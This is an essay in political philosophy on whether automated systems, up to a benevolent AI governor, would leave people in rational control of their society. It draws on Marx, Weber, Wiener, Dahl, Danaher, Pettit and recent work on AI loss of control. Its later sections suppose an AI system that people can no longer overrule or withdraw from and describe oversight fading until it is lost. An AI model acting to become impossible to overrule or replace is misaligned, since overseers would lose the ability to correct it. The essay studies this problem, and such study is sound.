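# Whether automated systems can preserve human rational control over society

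## What rational control over society means

Rational control over society is the ability of people, acting together, to set goals for their society, achieve them reliably and revise them for reasons they can examine. Some critics of automated government argue that people lose this ability when they hand the running of nature and society to machines, even if the machines treat them well. This argument belongs to political philosophy and the philosophy of technology, and draws on an ideal older than the computer. In this debate, an automated system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Examples range from a thermostat to a hypothetical program that allocates a country's steel, water and hospital beds.

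People can agree on every fact about such a program and still disagree about whether the society using it is in control, because they mean different things by "control", "rational" and "we".

### Marx and Weber

A famous statement of the ideal comes from Karl Marx, in *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death. Marx argues that people in every society must work to produce what they need. Freedom in that work can only mean that the "associated producers" regulate their exchange with nature rationally and control it in common, instead of being ruled by it as by a blind force. They should do this with the least effort and in conditions worthy of their human nature. For Marx, production still remains a realm of necessity even then. The true realm of freedom, in which people develop their powers as an end in itself, lies beyond production and depends on a shorter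 working day.

Marx asks for several things here, and a society could have some without the others. A machine that ran the farms and power stations with little waste and short hours would save effort and provide decent conditions, but it might leave nothing under the producers' common control. Marx can be read as supporting or opposing such a machine. If true freedom starts where necessary work stops, then perhaps regulating the necessities is exactly the chore to hand over. But earlier in the same chapter he complains that under capitalism the products of labour become independent powers that rule the people who made them, and a planning machine that nobody could redirect looks like one more such product.

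The word "rational" also needs clarifying. In *Sociological Categories of Economic Action*, Max Weber separated technical questions, which take an end as given and look for the best means, from economic questions, which compare ends. Whether to make a machine part out of iron or platinum is a technical question as long as there is enough of both metals for the job. It becomes an economic question once someone asks what else the platinum could be used for. Weber noted that a technique can be entirely rational even when it serves an end that nobody has, and gave the example of using the most modern methods to produce atmospheric air.

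Weber's better-known pair of terms applies a similar idea to whole economies. The dictionary entry *formal rationality* defines the term as the extent to which impersonal, quantitative calculation is possible and in use when a society provides for its needs. Money is the best instrument for such calculation. Substantive rationality is the extent to which the same provision serves some ultimate value, such as equality, status or social justice. For example, a relief office may know exactly what each sack of grain costs and still feed the wrong people. The possible values are endless, and Weber called substantive rationality "full of ambiguities", in a passage quoted in Elwell's *The Irrationality Factor (Part 1)*. Elwell equates formal rationality with means-ends reasoning in general, but Weber's pair mostly concerns institutions, so it is safer to keep formal rationality and means-ends reasoning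 apart.

To control society rationally, people need calculation to reach their goals reliably and some way to argue about whether those goals are worth reaching.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Marx and Weber do not say in these passages what a group must have to be in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues found that much of the writing about losing control to AI never defines control, so in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) they define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants.

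Each qualification excludes some outcomes. Faster-than-light travel is not attainable. A lottery win is possible, but no honest player can win reliably. The sun rises reliably, but nobody controls it, since it rises whatever people do. Plausibility also depends on the time and on who is asking. A moon landing was out of reach for most of history but was a practical goal by the mid-twentieth century.

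Chin and colleagues call whatever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach them a system. A thermostat is a system, and the person who sets the temperature is the entity. An entity can also be part of its own system. In the Apollo programme, the United States government set the goal and, together with up to 400,000 workers, was part of the system that reached it. Any society that governs itself is likewise both the entity and part of the system.

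The first of four conditions for rational control is that the entity can set goals and reset them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament still exists but fails this condition. Goals form a hierarchy, from ideals through strategy and tactics down to daily operations, and giving up a lower goal often saves a higher one. For example, a traveller stuck in traffic may change the route to save the flight, or change the flight to save the holiday.

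The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. If a bus company cuts routes using only data from its timetable app, it will overlook elderly passengers who do not use the app, and good decisions later in the loop cannot make up for that omission.

The system also needs requisite variety, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's condition that a controller have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A heater too weak for a blizzard doesn't meet this condition. Neither does a strong heater set never to run at full power, because only the responses a system will actually use count. Chin and colleagues treat a democracy's capacity to correct its mistakes as this kind of variety, and longer gaps between elections reduce it.

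Finally, sub-goals must align with the goals above them. A parcel company needs its drivers to aim to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter to the company whether they also hope to learn the guitar. Alignment often reduces variety, since a driver with no discretion cannot improvise when a road closes.

Chin and colleagues define control using a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" when the goal g is plausible and the system s is good enough to reach it reliably. An entity is in control *of a particular goal* g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. It is in control *without qualification* if every pair it chooses returns "yes". An entity can therefore control a goal without controlling every detail beneath it, as a shepherd with a dog controls the flock but not each sheep. Absolute control is impossible on this account, partly because any system with people in it leaves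 some decisions to them.

Under the unqualified version, an entity that sets itself only easy goals always counts as being in control, so a people who had learned to want whatever the administration was going to supply might count too. Chin and colleagues do say that the entity must be free to set its goals, and they worry about goals that drift, as when a research community slides from wanting good research to wanting many publications. But they offer no general test of whether a goal is still the entity's own. They also count companies as entities, and AI systems too if their behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, so a machine could be in control in their sense. Rational control over society adds two requirements to their definition. People acting together must set the goals, and they must be able to revise those goals for reasons they can examine.

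### Who is in control, and of what

Calling something "under control" leaves out who controls it and at what level, and Chin and colleagues insist on specifying both. For example, a parcel company controls whether parcels arrive on time, while the driver controls how the truck takes a corner. A trade union gives drivers more options, but their managers may experience it as a source of misalignment.

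It is hard to say who exercises control in a whole society. Chin and colleagues write that humanity has "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its goals emerge from the dealings of billions of people. But they find that humanity has sometimes behaved like a single entity. For example, people detected that CFC emissions were thinning the ozone layer, agreed to ban the chemicals and carried out the ban, and the layer has gradually recovered. States are an easier case because they have parliaments and budgets, though a state is not the same as the people who live in it.

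The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) approaches the question through technology. Engineers in the tradition of Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, have worried that a machine will escape its designer's control, like the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The essay contrasts this designer's point of view with the story of Jessica, a teenager whose hand-me-down laptop records her without her knowledge. She is a composite of real victims. Nobody set out to fail her, but the computer security field grew up serving armies and large organisations, and its tools suit them. Such organisations can control their own machines while people like Jessica cannot control theirs.

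Rational control over society requires at least that people have institutions through which they jointly set goals, contest them and change them. "We are in control" could also mean that each person controls the matters that affect her, but no large society offers that for its common affairs. The standard doesn't require unanimity. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, whom the essay quotes, held in 1973 that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good, and one way of living with that is an institution that lets the losers reopen a question. The standard does exclude a ministry, a company or a team of engineers setting the goals for everyone else, because that group would then be in control instead of society, even if the machinery worked as intended. Whether any society has met even this standard is disputed.

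Influence falls well short of control. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes towards more conservative positions, and the shift persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. A program that ranks posts for engagement can produce such a shift without anyone having chosen it, so quite possibly nobody controlled the outcome.

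A society can also be stable and comfortable without having rational control. It might have steady prices and a steady climate for a century but no means of choosing different ones. Chin and colleagues mention the comatose hospital patient as someone who has lost all ability to set goals, and excellent nursing would not restore that ability.

Control of the machine is the thing most likely to be mistaken for control of society. Most of the definitions of AI loss of control that Chin and colleagues review concern whether humans can constrain or oversee the machine. They argue that this differs from control over what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People might keep control over what they care about without directly controlling an AI system, and they can lose it even if no AI system gains any control, as when machine-made false evidence overwhelms the courts. Similarly,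 engineers who can shut down the program that runs a city's water supply control the program, but they may have little control over the water if a shutdown would leave the city without it.

### What people can hand over

A society can hand over to automated systems the execution of a decision, the choice of means or the choice of goals. Weber separates the last two by calling questions about means technical and questions about ends economic. But the same choice can concern means at one level of government and goals at another. If a ministry wants fewer road deaths and leaves the means to a program, the program can set speed limits. Those limits are a means for the ministry, but the police treat them as a goal.

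The terms on which a task or decision is handed over matter as much as what is handed over. Delegation means giving it to another while keeping both the authority and the practical means to take it back. Giving away either of these along with the decision is a surrender of control. A parliament with full legal power over a system would still have surrendered control if no living official knew how to replace that system. Weber took a similarly factual view of control over resources. Under his definition, it didn't matter whether law, convention or mere custom secured that control, as long as people could count on having it.

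The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant, which handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month. According to Chin and colleagues, service on unusual cases then got much worse, and the company committed to rehiring. Taking work back from an automated system in this way requires people who still know how to do it.

Five cases show how these distinctions apply as more of the decision passes to the machine.

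An automated irrigation valve opens when the soil dries past a set point. The farmer chose the crop and the set point, and can turn the valve by hand, so she has handed over only the execution of her decisions. Whether people have control also depends on whether we look at the farm or the district. If two hundred farms draw on one aquifer, every farmer may control her own field while the district runs out of water.

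An autopilot also chooses means, since it works out which movements will hold the course. The crew keep control of the destination and the authority to switch the autopilot off, but their practical ability to fly the aircraft depends on instruments and skill. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had the authority to fly the plane throughout, but according to Chin and colleagues, ice crystals obstructed the airspeed sensors and the unreliable readings ultimately led to a complete loss of control.

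A fixed rule for interest rates can be far simpler than an autopilot and still settle more of the choice of goals. Suppose a legislature orders its central bank to set the rate at 4 per cent when inflation is 2 per cent, and to add one and a half points for every further point of inflation. At 4 per cent inflation, the bank sets the rate at 7 per cent without further deliberation. But the choice of one and a half points reflects a view of how much lost work the country will accept to bring prices under control, which is a comparison of ends in Weber's sense. The legislature made that comparison once, when it wrote the rule. It has delegated the decision if it can still amend the rule, but surrendered it if it has put the rule beyond amendment.

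Automated benefit decisions affect people who had no part in choosing the system. In the Netherlands, AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. Chin and colleagues class this as a misalignment between a system and the body that deployed it, which is fair from the agency's point of view. An applicant who loses her income to a false flag loses control in a different way, and repairing the program later does not by itself give her any say over it. Officials may also never notice that they have chosen between goals, since any threshold for suspicion fixes how many honest claimants the state is willing to accuse to catch one cheat.

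**A system that manages a whole economy and its environment** would set output, prices, water use and emissions, monitor the results and adjust its own targets. It would put all of what Marx called the interchange with nature under a single regulator. In the other cases, a farmer, crew, legislature or court has authority over the machine. Here, either the people acting together have that authority or nobody does. They could in principle keep it by setting the highest goals themselves and retaining the means to replace the system. But their information would come largely through the system's sensors, and they would depend on it for food while they debated what to do.

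### Humane design

Humane design means making a system aim at the welfare and dignity of the people it affects. A humane benefits program would look for people who qualify and have not applied, and would count a false accusation as a serious harm. Humane design could improve all five cases, but it would not turn surrender into delegation in any of them. That difference depends on who can take the decision back, and humane design only concerns what the system aims at.

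Giving a system an aim also does not ensure the intended result. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* paraphrases Wiener as warning that ordinary language is too weak to specify properly what an automaton should do, and "welfare" and "dignity" are ordinary words. Somebody has to decide what they mean in practice, for instance whether dignity forbids a machine to overrule a patient who refuses treatment. If Rittel and Webber were right about pluralistic societies, any answer will be open to dispute. A designer might reply that self-government is part of dignity, and build the system to defer to the people it serves. Rational control would then be one of the system's design goals, but it would still matter who could remove that goal.

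## The argument that even a humane system surrenders control

If humane design does not determine who can take a decision back, people could live under a considerate automated system and still have lost control of their society. Critics of automated government go further and argue that they would have lost it. Their case has five premises:

1. Rational control requires that people themselves set and revise society's goals and judge how institutions pursue them.
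2. A system that runs natural and social processes must settle conflicts between goals, and so it chooses goals.
3. Its decisions will outrun what people can assess.
4. People will come to depend on the system so heavily that withdrawing from it costs too much.
5. Humane design settles how the system treats people, but not who decides.

The conclusion is that handing over the running of society on this scale surrenders control, even when the design is humane.

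Premise 1 follows from what rational control means, so people who care only about good results can accept it and ask why control matters. Premise 2 is less obvious. Suppose a program manages a river in a dry summer, under a law that requires it to protect both farming and wildlife. It can release water to the farms, which saves 200 jobs but kills 50,000 salmon, or leave the water in the river. If it gives every job one fixed weight and every salmon another, it releases the water when one job counts for more than 250 salmon. Whatever weights it uses set a rate of exchange between jobs and salmon, and the legislature may never have discussed one.

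The argument requires only that the people acting together did not make the choice. "Chooses goals" may be too strong a phrase for this, since a coin toss can also settle a conflict without the coin choosing anything. A legislature could set w itself, so premise 2 depends on scale. The legislature could rank in advance the handful of conflicts that one river raises, but a whole economy raises far more than it could list.

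Premise 3 is also ambiguous, because people who cannot judge the system's decisions may still be able to judge the results. A patient cannot assess each cut a surgeon makes, but she can tell whether she got better. The argument works only if people can judge neither the decisions nor the results. That could happen if the system supplies all the figures used to judge the results, or if nobody can tell what a different policy would have achieved.

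Two hypothetical benefits offices illustrate Premise 5. Both pay on time and treat claimants politely, but an elected board sets the rates in one and a program sets them in the other. Only the first office answers to voters. Even if the program were built to defer to the public, people would not control the decision unless they could force it to defer.

### In principle and in practice

The premises support two different arguments. The in-principle argument uses premises 1, 2 and 5, and should hold even if the system makes no mistakes, explains itself clearly and has an off switch that anyone could safely use. People would still have lost control because the system, not people, would be choosing between society's goals.

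This version has a gap. If people understand the system's decisions and can easily reverse them, they have only delegated them. To close the gap, a critic has to read premise 1 as saying that people control their society only while they are actually setting its goals. This seems too strict. A board that lets a company's director choose the year's priorities, and can reverse them at its next meeting, has not lost control of the company. Without the strict reading, the in-principle version works only against systems whose decisions people cannot reverse.

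The practical version uses premises 1, 3 and 4 to predict that people who start out able to judge and replace the system will lose both abilities over time. This applies whether or not the system chooses goals, because a parliament that sets every goal still loses control if it cannot tell how the system is pursuing them and cannot realistically change it. Humane design offers little protection against this. It may even speed up the loss, since people have less reason to maintain an alternative to a system that treats them well.

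The practical version of the argument is a prediction, so it needs evidence and can be true of one system and false of another. Independent audits and trained human staff would count against it wherever they worked, but they would not answer the strict version, which objects to the system making the choices at all. It's easy to switch from one version to the other, for instance by answering a proposal for better audits with the complaint that people should be deciding for themselves.

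### How "control" can change its meaning

The word "control" can also change meaning between premises. In premise 1 it means that people jointly set and revise their goals. When critics defend premise 2 by saying the system "controls" the river, they mean it determines how much water flows where. Premise 3 concerns oversight, premise 4 concerns the power to do without the machine, and premise 5 concerns the authority to decide.

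People can control a river even if a machine sets its flow, just as a shepherd controls a flock without controlling each sheep. To show that people have surrendered control, a critic has to show that the machine makes choices at the level people care about. How to weigh jobs against salmon is probably a choice at that level, while the minute at which a pump starts is not.

The meaning of "people" can shift too. Most citizens cannot assess a central bank's economic model, but a society with universities, auditors and opposition parties may be able to. Rational control belongs to people acting together, so showing that a system is too complicated for any one person to assess doesn't establish premise 3.

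The argument is clearest if "control" means the same thing throughout as it does in premise 1. The critic then has to show that automation takes away people's joint ability to set, achieve and revise their goals.

### The benevolent machine governor

If a machine governed a country well by everyone's standards but made the decisions itself, whether the people had lost control would depend on whether they could overrule it.

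In one variant, people can overrule the machine and sometimes do. Suppose the machine closes small rural hospitals because large ones save more lives, and an elected assembly votes to keep them open. Since the machine was governing well by everyone's standards, either the assembly has made a mistake or people have changed their minds about how much a nearby hospital is worth. In the second case, they have revised a goal, and the machine now works towards the new one. People are still in control, as long as the assembly can overrule the machine on the decisions that matter.

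Suppose that people can overrule the governor but never do. In one country where this is true, committees study and debate the governor's plans every year and always agree with them. In another, nobody has read a plan for decades. If the governor chose badly, the first country would notice and act, while the second would carry on as before. The first country has kept control, unless we accept the strict reading of premise 1. The second has lost control or is close to losing it, even though its constitution hasn't changed. A legal power can fade in this way. British monarchs can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and few people would expect a refusal to stand today.

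If people cannot overrule the system that governs them at all, they have lost control, however good the results. Even if it governs well by everyone's standards and will adapt when those standards change, so that people arguably still steer it, they would have no recourse if it stopped adapting. Philip Pettit's example of a kindly master, who could interfere at will but doesn't, raises the question of whether such dependence is bad in itself.

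Without the strict reading, the in-principle version of the argument shows a loss of control only where people cannot overrule the machine. The practical version predicts that countries will drift towards that point, as people overrule the machine less and less often, then stop, and eventually find that they can't. Counting how often they overrule it would not show when they lost the ability.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

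The premises have separate histories, and some are nearly as old as the computer. On 28 December 1948, the French newspaper *Le Monde* published an article about a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine, by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a keen interest in logic. He was reviewing Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published about two months earlier. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that almost no real computers existed at the time, and none in France.

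Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints Dubarle's French text. Dubarle imagines a machine that collects information about production and markets, then works out what will probably happen, given average human psychology and the measures available to the government. He then extends the idea to a state apparatus that covers all political decisions. He treats politics as a game in the sense of the mathematician John von Neumann, with many players and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every field and the sole supreme coordinator. The state could then make every other player choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using outside violence.

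This is close to premise 4, but Dubarle describes individual players who would lose too much by refusing the plan, while premise 4 concerns a whole society that would lose too much by abandoning the system. A society could in principle vote to scrap a plan that none of its members could defy alone.

Dubarle doubted that such a machine would arrive soon, because people react to the results of the game and their reactions change its rules. He cited the Gallup poll's failure in that year's American presidential election. He thought the predictions could be stable only if most players were unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or if people had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged players. He feared a world state in which deliberate injustice was the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness" of the masses.

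The goodwill condition describes people who could overrule the governor but choose never to. A governing machine might need such people because, according to Dubarle, its predictions work better if people don't change their minds. Under premise 1, however, they must be free to do so. A machine that updated its predictions quickly might not need people to be so predictable. Dubarle's world state also depends on injustice, so we can't infer from it whether a humane one would surrender control too.

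Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted much of this article but thought the real danger was that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He considered the machine itself far too crude to gain autonomous control over humanity. He thought that groups of policymakers applying game theory mechanically were already acting as a sort of governing machine on both sides of the Cold War.

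In Wiener's view, the public loses control to other people rather than to machines. This changes the remedy, since people can sometimes vote out or restrain a ruling group. But his confidence that machines would not take over themselves was provisional. He wrote that their inability to deal with the full range of human possibilities was the weakness that "saves us so far".

Wiener also gives a version of premise 1. He distinguishes "know-how", the ability to achieve our purposes, from "know-what", by which we determine what our purposes should be. His example is an engineer who bought an expensive player piano because he was interested in the mechanism, not particularly in the music. Wiener thought Americans had plenty of know-how but very little know-what, and would therefore accept a machine's decisions without asking much about the principles behind them.

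Wiener's warning about letting machines decide our conduct comes close to premise 3. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. If the machine can learn, it may not decide as we would have, or in ways we would accept. Wiener concluded that we should not let a machine decide our conduct unless we have examined how it works and know that it will act on principles we accept. Premise 3 adds the prediction that people will fail to meet this condition for safe use.

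### Anders, Habermas and Weizenbaum

The philosopher Günther Anders was concerned with what happens to people who hand over their decisions. *The obsolescence of politics* (Nosthoff and Maschewski, 2019) quotes his 1956 description of computers as "creatures onto which one can foist responsibility". In his account, the human washes his hands of the responsibility, partly grateful and partly triumphant. A mechanical "response" replaces responsibility, and instead of asking what we ought to do, we ask which move is correct, as in chess. For example, an official who once had to decide whether it was right to evict a family would now only check whether the program's answer was valid.

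This supports premise 1 by suggesting that people may stop judging even when nobody prevents them. It also helps explain premise 5, since the official would not have decided anything even if the program's answer were the kindest one available. In later work, Anders described a "passivity in the costume of activity", in which people take part constantly but only within limits that the technical system has already set. The citizens who never overrule the governor could be passive in this way even if they fill in its surveys every week.

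Anders's claims are hard to use as evidence because he exaggerated on purpose. In a 2026 interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, Nosthoff describes this as his method of extending the destructive tendencies he saw in technology into the future. She also mentions a partial counterexample to the idea that technical systems displace political purposes. The cybernetician Stafford Beer tried to help steer Chile's economy through Project Cybersyn in the early 1970s, and in her view he rarely lost sight of the project's political purpose.

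Jürgen Habermas's 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" helps explain why people might not notice that a system is choosing goals. The essay relies on a contrast between technical and practical questions. Voskuhl (2014) explains in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age* that Habermas uses "practical" to refer to ethics, politics and the nature of the good life, whereas in everyday English the word often means something closer to what he calls technical. For example, how to build a dam is a technical question, and whether to flood a valley for it is a practical one.

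Habermas argued that governments had come to treat politics as the technical task of keeping the economy stable and growing. That task seems to need experts more than public discussion, so citizens have less and less reason to debate how they want to live. He called this view of politics an ideology because it hides the difference between technical questions and questions about how to live. In the river example, people would think the program had found the right amount of water to release, when it had really applied a particular view about jobs and salmon.

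This supports premises 1 and 2, but it doesn't require a machine. Although Habermas did not think experts or machines had replaced politics anywhere, he thought the belief that they could was enough to discourage public debate. He didn't consider the loss complete, because he saw school and university students as a new source of protest.

The strongest early source for the practical version is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum argued that large programs often grow through years of patches by many programmers, until nobody understands them as a whole. He also argued that an institution can build a computer so deeply into its work that removing it would cripple the institution. These are premises 3 and 4, and they don't require a superhuman machine, since Weizenbaum drew them from ordinary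 software.

Weizenbaum also argued from principle. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires human judgment. He accepted that a computer might reach correct verdicts in court, but held that we still ought not to give it the job, because a machine does not share the human experience on which such judgments should rest. This is a reason to doubt the machine's fitness to judge. The argument about rational control has a different basis, since it would apply equally to a human ruler whom nobody could overrule.

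### Krook's version for AI

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of human tasks independently. He aligns it with the thesis of gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as machines replace their participation, but he assumes that the AGI acts in humanity's best interests. In his account, people still lose their autonomy because they keep handing decisions to a system that decides better than they do.

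Krook makes four assumptions. The first is that people have autonomy and no reward can compensate for losing it. The second is that AI will become smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks. The third is that people will outsource more and more decisions, until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves because the results would be worse. The fourth is that institutions will favour the machine's decisions and resist human ones. The growth of AI's abilities supports premise 3, while outsourcing and institutional resistance support premise 4. The stipulation that the AGI is benevolent allows for premise 5. The claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy goes beyond the five premises, which describe a loss of control without assessing how bad it would be.

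Krook uses "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life. This differs from a society's control over its common affairs, as his example of driverless cars shows. He cites insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. He imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the roads are dangerous. The owner has lost a choice about her own life, but society would still be in control if a parliament had required such cars after a public debate and could repeal the law the next year.

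Krook also compares life under AGI to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's affairs for that person's own good. His example is the singer Britney Spears, who lived under one from 2008 to 2021 and told a judge that she wanted her life back. The comparison conveys what it is like to have someone else make all your decisions. But many of her supporters said the arrangement was unfair, so her case cannot show what is wrong with a guardian who always acts well. The comparison is also limited because a judge can end a conservatorship, and it isn't clear who could end one over all of humanity.

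Krook cites a Microsoft study of 319 knowledge workers to show that people lose skills they no longer use. The workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This is relevant to premise 4, but the workers described their own effort, and people can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it.

The claim that deciding for ourselves would become illogical has a more basic problem. If a farming town and a fishing village want different things from the same river, greater intelligence can help them predict what each would lose under each option, but it may not settle whose interests should come first. Premise 2 is therefore a reason for people to keep making such decisions, even when the machine is much smarter than they are.

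The assumption that the AGI is benevolent also raises a problem. Krook says that people would lose their freedom even if the AGI's values matched theirs perfectly, and that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. If freedom matters that much to people, an AGI that shared their values would try to protect it, perhaps by declining to make some decisions for them. Krook could answer that people would press it to decide anyway because its answers would be better. The AGI would then have to choose between doing what people ask now and preserving their ability to ask for something else later.

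## Whether good rule is enough without control

Someone who cares only about results can agree that a benevolent machine governor takes away people's control and still want to live under it. They might argue that it doesn't matter who decides if nobody goes hungry and the rivers are clean. People defended the same position about human rulers long before computers existed.

### The case for rule by those who know best

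In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. The sailors have never studied navigation, and they dismiss the true navigator as a useless stargazer. For Plato, ruling is a skill like navigation, and philosophers should rule because they know what is good for the city. He expected rulers to be tempted to enrich themselves, so he denied his ruling class private wealth and families of their own. He thought a city is best governed when its rulers would rather be doing something else.

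The political scientist Robert Dahl called this view guardianship. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he set out the case for it before arguing against it. The argument is that to govern well, people have to understand what is good for everyone, want to bring it about, and know how to do so. If most adults will never meet all three conditions but a minority can, the minority should rule. Democracies already accept part of this reasoning, since they don't let children vote.

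Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) defends epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. Brennan thinks an ignorant electorate wrongs the people who have to live with its choices, just as a jury wrongs a man if it convicts him without listening to the evidence. One remedy he discusses is to give extra votes to people who pass a test. In another, everyone votes and takes a quiz on political facts, then statisticians use a model to estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and that estimate becomes the decision.

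The philosopher Richard Arneson defends instrumentalism, the more general view that only good results can justify authority. He points out that a vote gives each voter a little power over everyone else, and he denies that anyone has a basic right to such power. He supports democracy where it produces better results than the alternatives in the long run. By the same standard, a machine that reliably produced better results than democracy would have a stronger claim to rule.

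The usual objection to these schemes is that experts are selfish or partial. Engineers who own farms may send too much water to farmers, and a test for voters may favour the social groups that wrote it. A machine has no farm or relatives to favour. It might also be fairer than officials who don't notice their own prejudices. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automated profiling could protect minorities from biased officials. Zarsky also suggests that some unease about automation may come from a privileged majority that prefers the burden to fall on minorities. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful programmers might reduce those biases.

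Anyone who still objects to the benevolent machine governor therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on corrupt or prejudiced rulers.

### Dahl's objections to guardianship

Dahl thought advocates of guardianship confused relying on experts with being ruled by them. A patient listens to her doctor but decides for herself whether to have an operation, and she can find another doctor. She has delegated part of her care, whereas people under guardians have surrendered control.

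He also denied that anyone has the knowledge guardians would need. Governing involves choosing between goals, and technical training doesn't settle such choices. For example, a physicist who understands nuclear warheads has no special insight into how many deaths a country should risk to deter an attack. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about computers, that there is no established science for choosing what goal to optimise for.

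Dahl also objected that power corrupts, that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, and that people who take no part in governing get little practice making responsible moral choices.

A machine would weaken some of these objections more than others. We have already assumed that it would not be corrupt. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent system might meet the demands for knowledge that Dahl thought no human could meet. It might even predict better than a farmer how a drought would affect her. But, as with the AGI that Krook imagines, greater intelligence may not settle whose interests should come first. People would also lose moral practice under any ruler, good or bad, though an instrumentalist could treat that loss as one more bad result and weigh it against longer lives and cleaner rivers.

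### Estlund on experts and bosses

David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from one to the other the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour ought to eat, but she has no right to lock his fridge. Estlund's argument runs roughly as follows:

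1. Nobody has authority over other people without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept.
2. Whichever group someone proposes as the wise rulers, some reasonable people will doubt its wisdom or suspect it of hidden bias.
3. So no group has authority just because it is wise.

Rost sees this distinction as implicit in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court also required warnings about the program's limits. Rost adds that even a more accurate program would not have had the right to decide who goes to prison.

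Critics of Estlund can reply that some thoughtful people reject majority rule too, so democracy may also fail his test. Estlund answers that equal voting needs less justification because it doesn't rank any citizen above another. But a machine governor doesn't rank citizens either. Since everyone also agrees that it governs well, premise 2 looks much weaker against a machine than against a council of professors.

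People can agree that a machine governs well without agreeing that it should govern, just as a man can think a chef is excellent without wanting her to choose his dinner every night. If everyone did agree that the machine should govern, its authority would come from their agreement rather than its expertise, and we would have to ask whether they could withdraw that agreement.

### Danaher on opaque decisions

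Danaher modelled his own argument on Estlund's. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part, which can happen without any machine seizing power. His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for active participation and understanding.

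He concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so books may sit beside kitchen equipment. The system wastes less space and works faster, but workers cannot find anything without a route from the algorithm. They understand what the system is for but could not do its work themselves. Danaher fears that public decision-making could likewise move from systems people can follow to ones they cannot.

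One reply is that a rough understanding is enough, so a taxpayer might only need to know that the program picks out likely tax evaders. Danaher disagrees because he thinks respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they can scrutinise the factors behind a decision, though not every line of code. He sees three obstacles to such scrutiny: companies and governments keep programs secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and new algorithms run on top of many older ones.

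Premise 1 could also count against governments run by people, since few citizens understand their country's tax law. Danaher's standard is more plausible if institutions can do some of the scrutiny for everyone else.

He also stops short of calling for a ban on algorithmic rule. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, and he warns against simply dismantling these systems, since a program that catches tax evaders helps pay for public services. Good results therefore count in a machine's favour, even if its opacity counts against it. His argument also has much less force against a system that explains its decisions and lets people take part in them.

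In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies the problem with opacity. In his view, secrecy undermines a government's legitimacy because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' duties to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have duties of this kind, so he thinks the usual standards for human government may not apply to them. But the people who install an algorithm to govern do have duties. If a minister must give reasons for closing a hospital, it would be strange if she could escape that duty by buying a program that makes the decision without explanation.

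### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's argument applies to a ruler who explains everything and never makes a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revives an old idea of freedom as the absence of domination. Domination means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. The argument has two premises:

1. A person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will.
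2. A kindly slave master has that power over his slaves, even if he never uses it.

The slaves of a kind master are still not free. They can go where they like, but only as long as he lets them, and they have reason to keep him in a good mood.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligent machine that could interfere in our choices without regard to our interests would make us unfree even if it were friendly. He starts from Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets, and argues that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

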